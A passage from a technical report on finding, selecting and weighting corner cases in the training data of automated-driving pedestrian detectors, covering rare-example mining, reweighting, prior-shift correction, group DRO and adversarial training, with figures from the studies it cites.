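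Under this definition, a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. If a team adds 3,000 snow images, snow no longer counts, even if the detector still misses pedestrians in snow. The definition can help a team find gaps in its training data, but it is a poor guide to what the test data should contain. As this report uses the term, snow remains a corner case as long as the detector rarely encounters it in use and is likely to make errors in it.

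Almost every photograph is unique, so the probability of an exact image is of little use to a developer. Schmidt and colleagues instead estimated how common an image's features were inside a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without adverse weather. They scored how well this estimate separated Cityscapes from other data, with 50% being chance and 100% perfect. The score was 99.89% for real images of fog, rain, snow and night, and 99.86% for A2D2, a German data set included as an example of a change in domain. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore not necessarily dangerous, and a team that selected images by this measure alone might spend as much on labelling ordinary streets photographed with another camera as on labelling snow.

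### Checking a candidate

The team should check each candidate, whichever definition produced it, before paying for labels or more recordings. The first check is whether the candidate falls within the system's operational design domain (ODD). Left-hand traffic is a corner case for a car approved throughout Europe, but it lies outside the ODD of a car approved only for mainland Europe. Such recordings may still help a team test whether the system detects that it has left its ODD.

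The team should also check that a correct answer exists and that the sensor data contain enough information to find it. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hidden behind a wall, whose shadow is visible on the road. If the label marks a pedestrian behind the wall, training rewards the detector for guessing where a hidden person is. The team could label the shadow instead, or leave the case to the part of the system that chooses a safe speed. To test whether an image has a clear answer, the team can ask two people to label it without seeing what happens next. If they cannot agree, there is no clear answer for the detector to learn.

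Whether an error matters depends on the application. Song, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring ML testing in practice*, worked with a team at Axis Communications that develops software for counting people in places such as shopping malls. The team largely ignores corner cases, because missing one person in a funny hat barely changes the hourly count. In security surveillance, however, an intruder crawling under the camera is a critical case. Although both applications detect people in video, a corner-case collection that suits one could be largely useless for the other.

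Finally, the case should represent a class of situations that will occur again. The person pictured in a cab advertisement belongs to the same class as people pictured on bus shelters, on posters and in shop windows, and a team can collect varied examples of it. A bear might represent large animals on the road. If the team cannot describe the situation without referring to one particular recording, the case is probably a one-off, and adding the recording may teach the model little beyond that scene.

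### Rare inputs and hard inputs

A detector may fail on an object because its training data contained few similar ones, or because the sensor data do not show the object clearly. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) call the first kind of object *rare* and the second *hard*. More examples can help with a rare object, such as an oddly shaped truck, but may do little for a hard one, such as a car with only a few lidar points on it. Working at Waymo, they tested whether separating the two would improve the choice of data to label.

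They used the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They trained a vehicle detector on 10% of the training data with full labels and treated the remaining 90% as unlabelled. Each selection method could then choose 1,268 of the remaining *tracks* (about 3%) for labelling, where a track follows one object through a recording. They measured performance on vehicles longer than seven metres as a simple stand-in for rare vehicles, since about 96% of vehicles were shorter.

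Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting values, then looked for objects that the detectors scored very differently. This disagreement occurs for hard objects as well as rare ones, so they discarded any object that had 200 or fewer lidar points or was at least 50 metres away.

Another method estimated rarity directly. It took the detector's internal description of each object, reduced it to ten numbers and fitted a *normalizing flow*, a model that estimates how probable a given set of numbers is. The rarity score was

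r = −log p(x),

so the least probable objects went to the labellers first. Before labelling a track, a person checked that the object really existed.

The results below use average precision, the metric set for the stop-sign detector, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 50%.

| Tracks chosen for labelling | Share that were large vehicles | Score on regular vehicles | Score on large vehicles |
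|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.864 | 0.350 |
| At random | 2.60% | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| By disagreement | 13.72% | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| By disagreement, without hard objects | 24.61% | 0.893 | 0.478 |
| By estimated rarity | 30.60% | 0.888 | 0.483 |

Selecting by disagreement yielded about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 from random selection, but the detector's score on large vehicles did not improve. Filtering out hard objects raised the number to about 312 and the score to 0.478. The extra vehicles may explain part of this gain, but the earlier increase from 33 to 174 had not improved the score, which suggests that many of those 174 were too distant or too sparsely scanned to be useful.

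Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden labels to select tracks on which the detector had made errors or had low confidence. With this selection, the score on large vehicles was only 0.341, so a model's failures are not always good training data.

Their best results came from combining both ideas and using a stronger model to label everything that people had not labeled. This raised the score on large vehicles from 0.419 to 0.571, while the score on regular vehicles barely changed (0.909 compared with 0.910). The paper's headline improvement of 30.97% is relative and is consistent with the baseline of 0.436 in its opening chart. Measured from 0.419, the improvement would be about 36%.

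When people labelled 6% of the remaining tracks, the detector scored 0.612 on large vehicles, slightly above the 0.602 of a detector trained on all the labels. Under a stricter test that required 70% overlap between boxes, the best score was 0.443, even with 9% of the tracks labelled, compared with 0.458 for full labelling. Rare-example mining therefore saved a great deal of labelling, but it matched full labelling only when the detector did not have to locate each vehicle as precisely.

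A smaller experiment on pedestrians had a similar result. With equal labelling budgets, mining raised the score on the rarest 5% of pedestrians from 0.038 to 0.060. A detector trained on all the labels reached only 0.111, so all three detectors performed very badly on this group. The test may favour mining, because the researchers used the flow model to decide which pedestrians were rarest, and the mining method relied on the same kind of estimate.

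The filter for hard objects needs care in a safety application because it can discard the cases that worry the developers. A child who is almost completely hidden, for example, may produce fewer than ten lidar points, the threshold for pedestrians. Recordings of such cases can still show where the system needs another sensor or a lower speed. Rarity scores also pick up labelling mistakes. The rarest objects in the Waymo data included truck loading ramps, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also boxes that people had labelled incorrectly.

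### Searching by description

More recent methods use *vision-language models*, which can describe an image in words. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), from the robotaxi company Cruise, used such a model to describe each image, reduced the descriptions to keywords and counted how often each keyword occurred in the whole collection. For object detection, it ranked images by their least common keyword. Suppose "road" occurs 12,000 times, "car" 9,000 times and "horse" three times. An image with all three keywords ranks as very rare because of "horse", whereas ranking by average keyword frequency, about 7,000 here, would make it look ordinary.

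Directly prompting a model to identify unusual images would produce output that reflects its own training data. A tram, for example, may be unusual on the internet but common in the city where the cars drive.

On an image-classification benchmark, the keyword score found many more examples from the rarest classes than a measure of the classifier's uncertainty did. The two signals were also largely independent, so Ye and colleagues combined them. Their procedure selects every image for which no other image scores at least as high on all measures and higher on at least one. It then removes those images from the pool and repeats the step until it has enough. This avoids having to decide how to weight uncertainty against rarity. Across two image-classification benchmarks and the Waymo data, they report improvements of 10% to 50% over the baseline methods.

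A team that already knows what it lacks can search for that directly. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, used descriptions of objects in camera images to choose training scenes for a 3D detector. The data came from nuScenes, a driving data set in which cars outnumber bicycles by more than 40 to one. All but one of the detectors below trained on 20% of the data, and the scores are average precision in percent:

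| Training data | All classes | Motorcycles | Bicycles | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at random | 43.3 | 31.1 | 7.5 | 59.7 |
| 10% at random, 10% with rare objects of any kind | 44.0 | 31.2 | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| 10% at random, 10% chosen for motorcycles and bicycles | 44.7 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 58.1 |
| All the data | 56.3 | 55.3 | 37.4 | 66.2 |

Searching for anything unusual hardly improved bicycle detection, whereas searching for bicycles and motorcycles raised the scores for both by more than three points. The score for buses fell by 1.6 points, an example of how enriching a training set can reduce performance on other classes.

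Tsujimoto describes the method as reaching 80% of the full data set's performance with 20% of the data. A random 20% reached 77%, so the selection added only three percentage points. Even the targeted detector scored far below the one trained on the full data set. Tsujimoto leaves for future work a comparison with methods that select hard examples.

### Fleet recordings, staged scenes and simulation

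Mining a fleet's recordings yields real scenes from real sensors, but only scenes the vehicles encounter. If 100 vehicles each drive 200 kilometres a day, they will meet a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres about seven times a year. The sample will also reflect the fleet's routes and working hours, and if safety drivers avoid bad weather, the recordings will show little of it.

The search method also adds bias. Jiang and colleagues scored objects their detector had found, and Tsujimoto started with objects found by a camera-based detector. An object that the detector misses completely never receives a rarity score, though it may be the most important one in the recording. Searching descriptions of whole images can reveal some of these objects, and so can comparing sensors, for instance by looking for obstacles that the lidar detects but the camera-based detector misses.

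Staged recordings let a team choose the event and change one condition at a time. For the construction trailer scene, it could have an actor step out at different distances and repeat the sequence at dusk. The images are easy to label correctly because the team knows where the actor was. But every image from one staging shows the same actor, trailer and road, and trailers may become correlated with people in the dataset, just as darkness is correlated with pedestrians when every night image contains one. Teams should therefore vary the actors and locations, record the same scene without the person, and count separate stagings instead of images. For collisions and other dangerous events, they have to use dummies, which do not move or reflect radar exactly as people do.

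Simulation removes the danger and provides exact labels, but its scenes contain only what its designers thought to include. Its sensor data may also be wrong in ways a person would not notice. Adding an effect to real images is more limited but keeps the original street and camera. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of road images with obstacles such as lost cargo, and tested two networks that look for unfamiliar objects. At a setting that found 95% of the obstacle area, one network wrongly flagged 26.1% of the remaining area in clear images and 45.4% in the lightest fog. For the other network, the figure hardly changed, from 16.8% to 16.0%. Whether obstacles in fog are worth collecting therefore depends partly on the model.

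Artificial conditions can also be too mild to add much. Schmidt and colleagues could barely distinguish the lightest fog from clear weather in fogged versions of Cityscapes using the network's internal features. Their score was 67.8%, where chance is 50%, compared with 98.5% for the densest fog. One network's accuracy in classifying pixels fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 68.5% in the densest.

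These experiments measure how networks respond to artificial fog, but they don't show whether training on it helps in real fog. A team can test this by training one detector with generated fog images and another with the same number of additional clear images, then comparing their miss rates and false alarms on real fog that neither has seen. A third detector, trained with a small number of real fog images, would show whether generating scenes helps more than another week of recording. If the generated images improve results only on other generated images, the detector has learned to handle the simulator's fog but not real fog.

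## Choosing the share of rare cases in the training set

Once a team has collected and labelled its corner cases, it has to decide how much they should influence training. Suppose it has 99,000 ordinary images and 1,000 corner cases. It could train on them in those proportions, show the corner cases to the network more often, count errors on them more heavily, or discard some of the ordinary images. The last three options give corner cases more weight in the training loss.

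### The mixed training objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make its average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Statisticians call this average the *risk*. If a is the share of corner cases, the objective is

R(θ) = (1 − a) × R_ordinary(θ) + a × R_corner(θ)

where R_ordinary is the average loss on ordinary examples and R_corner the average loss on corner cases. In the set above, a is 1%. To raise it to 20%, the team can multiply the loss on each corner case by 20 and the loss on each ordinary image by about 0.81. A corner case then counts about 25 times as much as an ordinary image.

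If a equals the field share, the objective estimates the average loss in use. One reason to choose a higher value is that errors on corner cases may do more harm. If such an error does k times the harm of an ordinary one, and p is the field share, then minimising expected harm means setting

a = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With p = 1% and k = 10, this gives a share of 9.2%. A half-and-half mix would require k = 99, so harm alone seldom justifies a very high share. A second reason for raising the share is that a network may learn little from examples that make up 1% of its training data, but no formula gives the share it needs.

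### When a larger share has a cost

If training finds the best possible parameters for each value of a, raising a never increases the corner-case risk on the training data and never reduces the ordinary risk. The ordinary risk stays the same if one set of parameters minimises both risks, and usually rises if none does.

A simple model often cannot minimise its errors on both common and rare cases. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a more complicated curve. The line cannot match the whole curve, and the weights on the examples determine where it is wrong. A small network that must run in real time on a vehicle's computer may have the same problem. A larger network that can tell fog from clear weather can learn different features for each, so improving its accuracy in fog need not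 reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

A larger network does not help when an ordinary input and a corner case look the same. If a dim vertical shape is nearly always a post in ordinary scenes but usually a person in the collected corner cases, the network can give only one answer for that shape, and the value of a determines which answer it gives.

A large a also risks overfitting when corner cases are scarce. At a = 50%, each of the 1,000 corner cases counts 99 times as much as an ordinary image. The network trains on the same few scenes repeatedly and may memorise them without learning anything that helps on new ones. Its training loss on corner cases would then fall while its miss rate on the road stayed the same.

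Labelling errors also gain influence as a increases. If 1% of the ordinary labels and 8% of the corner-case labels are wrong, wrong labels carry about 1.1% of the weight in the objective at a = 1% and 4.5% at a = 50%.

### Why reweighting may change little

*Reweighting*, or counting errors on rare cases more heavily, raises a without new images, but it may have little effect on a large network. Such a network can often fit every example in its training set, which brings the training risks on both common and rare cases close to zero. Any weighted average of the two risks is then also close to zero.

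Byrd and Lipton tested how much reweighting matters in this situation. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 *epochs* (passes through the training data), the effect had almost vanished. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% is slightly inflated relative to the 78% because each weighted model's answer was a majority vote over nine training runs, but the results still make a large effect of the weights unlikely.

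The theory behind the experiment concerns linear networks trained on data that a boundary can separate perfectly. With long training, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not how often they occur, so repeating them does not move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical account of the effect for deep networks.

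Reweighting can still work if something keeps the network from fitting its training data completely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps parameters small, restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping early also preserves the effect. A language model that developers normally train for three or four epochs needed over 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. Reported success with reweighting may therefore depend on the length of training, and the same weights could have no effect in a longer run.

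Removing images had a clearer effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss did not undo this. A perception team can therefore change a network more dependably by adding distinct corner cases or removing ordinary images than by reweighting the loss.

### How enrichment causes false alarms

A detector that estimates probabilities combines two things: how strongly the image suggests a pedestrian, and how common pedestrians were in its training data. Suppose that it examines separate regions of an image, and that in one region it finds evidence, such as a blurred upright outline, that is 20 times likelier with a pedestrian than without. Bayes' theorem gives

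odds of a pedestrian = odds before seeing the evidence × 20.

Suppose a region's appearance is 20 times as likely if the region contains a pedestrian as if it doesn't. If pedestrians fill 1% of regions in use, the odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 99 before taking the appearance into account and 20 to 99 after, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. If pedestrians filled 50% of regions in the training set, the starting odds would be 1 to 1, and the detector would give the same region a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

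Given the same evidence, a system that brakes when the estimated probability is above 50% would ignore the region in one case and brake in the other. Out of 100 such regions on the road, about 83 would contain no pedestrian. The detector may have learned accurately what pedestrians look like and still raise these false alarms, because half the regions in its training set contained one.

The effect occurs in decision trees as well as networks. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes how increasing one class's share of the training set moves the boundary between classes, so the model assigns more cases to that class.

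### Correcting for the proportions in the training set

When only the proportions of the classes differ between training and use, researchers speak of *prior shift*. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), it often arises because someone has over-represented a rare class on purpose, and it needs no retraining. With π for the share of pedestrians, the correction is

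odds in use = odds from the detector × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

In the example, the detector's odds are 20, the factor for use is 1/99 and the factor for training is 1. The resulting odds are 20/99, which is again a probability of 17%.

The correction matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence were 100,000 times more likely with a pedestrian present than without one, the correction would only lower the detector's estimate from 99.999% to 99.9%. The correction also requires the detector's original probabilities to be sensible. Networks that fit their training data completely tend to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a team should calibrate the detector before applying the correction.

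If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the system should react to any probability of a pedestrian above 1/11, or about 9%, so it should still react to the corrected 17%. The team should apply this threshold only to corrected probabilities. Otherwise it would allow for the danger of misses twice, in the training mix and in the threshold. An uncorrected 9% from the detector trained on the balanced set corresponds to a real probability of about 0.1%, so the vehicle would brake even when a pedestrian is very unlikely.

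The calculation is valid only if each class looks the same in training and in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) defines prior shift as a change in class proportions while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Enrichment with corner cases usually breaks this condition, because the added pedestrians are unusual ones, such as people in the dark, half hidden or in wheelchairs.

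Suppose that half the training regions come from night scenes, and that pedestrians fill 80% of the night regions but 20% of the day regions. Overall they fill 50%. In use they fill 1% of regions by day and by night. A region with the same 20-fold evidence then gives these results:

| | Detector's estimate | After one overall correction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 98.8% | 44.7% | 16.8% |
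| Day | 95.2% if trained on balanced day scenes, 83.3% here | 4.8% | 16.8% |

The overall correction makes the detector report pedestrians too readily at night and not readily enough by day, when its estimate falls below the 9% threshold. The team could correct each stratum separately, using its own training and field shares. Or it could avoid the problem by adding images of empty night streets along with the occupied ones, until pedestrians are as common in the night images as on the road at night. *Shift Happens* (2021) classes this kind of change as *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more frequent but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same.

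Because field shares vary from place to place, a correction based on a city centre would produce too many false alarms on a motorway.

### A comparison in simulated traffic

Adding corner cases to a training set often also adds more of the objects they contain, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022), in *A-Eye*, did this with a driving simulator. Their network performed *semantic segmentation*, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. One person drove while seeing only the network's output. A second person saw the normal picture and took over when the situation became dangerous, and the three seconds before each intervention were saved.

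To collect corner cases quickly, they used a network they had deliberately stopped training after five epochs. They chose 50 recordings involving pedestrians, totaling 1,500 frames, and used them to replace the same number of original training frames. The original set had 85 scenes of 60 frames each, so corner cases made up about 29% of the new one. A third set of the same size had no recorded corner cases but more pedestrians, with roughly as many pedestrian pixels per scene as the corner-case set.

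They then trained a network on each set for 200 epochs and tested it on 21 new critical scenes and 21 ordinary ones. The scores below are *intersection over union*, the area that both prediction and truth cover as a percentage of the area that either covers.

| Training set | Pedestrians, critical scenes | All classes, critical scenes | Pedestrians, ordinary scenes | All classes, ordinary scenes |
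|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 46.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| More pedestrians | 54.0 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Corner cases | 56.8 | 71.7 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

Corner cases raised the pedestrian score in critical scenes by 10.8 points, but adding pedestrians without corner cases raised it by 8.0, about three quarters as much. The paper's text instead reports a gain of 2.19% from corner cases and no benefit from extra pedestrians, which matches the scores for all classes but not those for pedestrians.

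In ordinary scenes, the network trained on corner cases recognised pedestrians better than the one trained on the natural mix, but less well than the one trained on more pedestrians. It also recognised other classes less well overall. The average over all classes fell by 0.9 points. If that average covers all 16 classes in the training data, the other 15 lost about 1.3 points each on average.

Kowol and colleagues also sent the drivers out again with each network, without telling them which was which. They recorded 13 interventions in 121 km with the natural mix, 21 in 163 km with more pedestrians and 11 in 153 km with corner cases. The network trained with corner cases had the lowest rate, but the counts are so small that chance could explain the differences.

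All the scenes were simulated in good weather, and the test cases came from the same rig and two drivers as the training cases. The scores are averages over five runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied. They also combine missed pedestrian pixels with false ones, so they do not show whether false alarms increased. The experiment tested only one corner-case share, 29%, so it cannot show whether 10% would have worked as well.

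An average over classes can also hide a loss in one of them. When Tsujimoto selected real driving scenes with bicycles and motorcycles, the score for buses fell, but the average rose because it gives rare and common classes equal weight.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of fixing a in advance, a team can let training adjust it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the largest of the group risks:

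minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

Their algorithm, *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. They tested it on three datasets, each with a small group of examples that doesn't fit a pattern in the rest. In Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, 1,387 of 162,770 faces are of blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to determine whether one follows from the other or contradicts it.

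With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly all their training data, and group DRO had the problem that Byrd and Lipton had described. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. With a much stronger L2 penalty, which kept the networks from fitting all the training data, it was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO.

The next table shows the results after a wider search for good settings. "Upweighting" means drawing examples from each group equally often.

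| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe the drop in average accuracy as small, but whether it is small depends on how rare the group is. In 100,000 photographs with the same mix as CelebA, about 850 would show blond men. If they are the group with 47.8% accuracy, group DRO would avoid about 350 errors on them, but the total number of errors would rise by 2,000. It would therefore add nearly seven errors on other photographs for each error it avoided on blond men. A perception team could accept that exchange if an error on the rare group did more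 than seven times as much harm as an error on the others, but probably not otherwise.

One variant gave small groups extra weight, controlled by a single number. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When the researchers set the number too high, accuracy kept rising on the small groups but fell on the large ones.

### Simple balancing

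Much simpler methods come close to these results. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with drawing from each group equally often and with *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Their worst-group accuracies, in percent, include a fourth dataset of online comments:

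| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal drawing | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Subsampling Waterbirds leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, yet it produced the best score on that dataset. It also depended least on other settings. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points with subsampling and 12 with equal drawing, in line with Byrd and Lipton's results. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy, since so few images are enough. Losing the variety in 95% of its ordinary scenes would probably make a pedestrian detector worse, but the study reports no average accuracies, so it doesn't show whether subsampling has this effect.

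Ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst CelebA group in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, compared with 47.8% in those by Sagawa and colleagues. The difference is probably due to how the settings were chosen. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each method and kept the model that did best on the worst group of a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team can therefore lose more by selecting the wrong model than it gains by balancing the data, and it needs validation data with group labels even if it trains on the natural mix.

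### Hard examples and examples that no model learns

A high share of corner cases helps only if the network can learn from them. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied *data pruning*, or ranking training examples by difficulty and keeping only some of them. They found that which examples to keep depends on the initial amount of data. Training on the hardest examples works better when data are plentiful, because the model has already learned what it can from the easy ones, but easy examples are better when data are scarce, because hard ones refine a boundary that the model has not yet found.

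They derived this mathematically for a simple linear classifier and observed the same reversal in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set, the best methods could discard about 20% of the images without hurting performance. All the methods they tested there made the imbalance between classes worse, so they had to rebalance the classes to maintain performance.

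A large driving dataset may contain a million pedestrians but only 200 in wheelchairs. Sorscher and colleagues found that it is better to keep easy examples when data is scarce and hard ones when it is plentiful, but they did not test whether this holds for individual groups within a dataset. If it does, the team should begin with clearly visible wheelchair users and add half-hidden ones later, while for ordinary pedestrians it could already favour the difficult images.

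Rankings of difficulty are also imperfect, which limits how much data a team can usefully discard. In the theoretical model, if the ranking is based on a boundary 10 degrees away from the correct one, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset is pointless. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly finds that selection by score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains, and that most such methods then do worse than random selection.

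Models learn nothing from some hard examples. In *active learning*, a partly trained model helps choose the next examples to label, usually those it is least certain about. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None was reliably better than choosing examples at random, and some were worse.

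To find out why, they recorded a model's confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. The researchers inspected 100 of these from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to recognisable groups, such as questions that required reading a sign, knowing a fact not shown in the image or guessing which of several objects the question referred to. The active-learning methods chose many such questions early because a model is also uncertain about questions it cannot answer. After Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, the methods needed only half to a third as many labels as random selection.

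Answering questions is a different task from detecting pedestrians, but a driving dataset can contain similar groups, such as people who appear as three lidar points. If 30% of the corner cases are unlearnable and a is 50%, then 15% of the objective goes to examples that the network can only memorise. Before raising a, a team can train once on all its labelled data, list the examples on which the network's confidence never rose, and review them by hand. Some will have wrong labels, some will lack the necessary information, and some will be important cases that are too scarce in the set. Deleting the whole list automatically would remove these important cases, when the team needs to collect more of them.

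### Finding the share by experiment

Most of these experiments are from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers much smaller than current perception models, so their figures do not transfer directly to a new detector. A team can measure the effect on its own system by training the same network with different shares of rare cases, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Before the experiment starts, the team needs two internal test sets: a representative set to measure ordinary misses and false alarms, and an enriched set to measure corner-case misses. The team should not use the verification data in the experiment, because choosing a, the share of corner cases in the training set, is part of development. It should also decide how to raise a, preferably with distinct images, and keep the number of training steps the same for every value. Otherwise a detector trained on more corner cases may improve only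 because it trained for longer.

Each value of a needs several training runs with different random starting values, to show how much the results vary by chance. Another set of runs should add ordinary images of the same objects instead of corner cases, as in *A-Eye*. If those runs do just as well, the team needs more images of pedestrians but doesn't have to search for unusual ones.

The team then corrects the probabilities for the proportions in each training set and applies the same threshold to all the detectors. Without this step, a detector trained with more pedestrians would appear to miss fewer of them only because it reports them more readily. Finally, the team plots ordinary misses, corner-case misses and false alarms against a. The hypothetical results below begin with detector A from the report's first example and end with detector B. The last column counts misses in 100,000 encounters,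 1% of them corner cases, and counts each corner-case miss three times because it does more harm.

| Share a | Ordinary miss rate | Corner-case miss rate | False alarms per 10,000 km | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 30% | 20 | 1,890 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 19% | 20 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 14% | 21 | 1,509 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 26 | 1,533 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 10% | 38 | 1,785 |

Corner cases can make up as much as 5% of the training set without increasing ordinary misses or false alarms. Beyond 20%, the corner-case miss rate hardly improves, while ordinary misses and false alarms increase. The weighted total of these errors is lowest at 10%. This is higher than the 2.9% given by the formula for harm alone, because this network learns too little from corner cases when they are that rare in training.

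The miss rates for 10% and 20% are too close to show which share is better. With 500 corner cases in the enriched set, a measured miss rate of 14% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The team could test more cases or choose 10% because it produces fewer false alarms.

If no value of a gives acceptable results, a better compromise may still exist. Sagawa and colleagues show that for models such as neural networks, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the best worst-group result. The team could try group DRO, a larger network or a stronger penalty on the parameters. Each of these changes the curves, so the team has to vary a again. It also has to do so when the collection of corner cases grows, because 10,000 distinct cases can make up a higher share of the training set than 1,000 without the network seeing each one more often.

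## Training on corrupted and adversarial images

Developers who cannot find enough corner cases can make more by altering the images they already have. They can add noise, blur or artificial fog, or compute the small change that most increases the current model's error. Altered images take little effort to make and usually keep their labels, so a team can produce large numbers of them. However, training on them can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and training on one kind of alteration can make a network worse at handling another.

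### How adversarial training works

When researchers compute an adversarial perturbation to make a model fail, they typically set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. With ε = 8/255, each value may rise or fall by up to eight of 255 grey levels. *Adversarial training* exposes the network to such changes while it learns. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

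minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training image with label y, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the network with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximum is a search for the worst permitted change to each image. The training program starts from a small random change, calculates which direction to move each pixel to increase the loss, moves all the pixels slightly, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. After several such steps, the outer update adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. The program must then search again, because the worst change for the old parameters may be harmless with the new ones. With ten search steps, each update needs about 11 passes through the network instead of one.

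Tsipras and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training, training on adversarial images only, and an even mix of adversarial and unaltered images. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on attacked ones:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Half adversarial | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 92.2% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 69.1% | 89.6% / 69.9% |
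| 4 grey levels | 92.2% / 0.1% | 88.3% / 55.6% | 86.5% / 57.8% |
| 8 grey levels | 92.2% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 37.6% | 79.6% / 41.9% |

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. With perturbations of eight grey levels, making half the training images adversarial lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 7.5 points and raises it on attacked images by 37.6. Making the other half adversarial too lowers accuracy on unaltered images by a further 5.2 points and raises it on attacked images by only 4.4. As with natural corner cases, most of the benefit comes from the first part of the increase.

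### A problem in which the loss is unavoidable

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built a classification problem in which no training method can avoid it. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the correct class with probability p (not the field share here) and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

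Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. If p is 95%, a classifier that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the reliable feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

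Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − d, then

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × d.

With p = 95% and d = 1%, the limit is 19 × 1% = 19%. The reasoning is easiest to follow with these numbers:

1. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it. A classifier that follows the reliable feature here makes an error.
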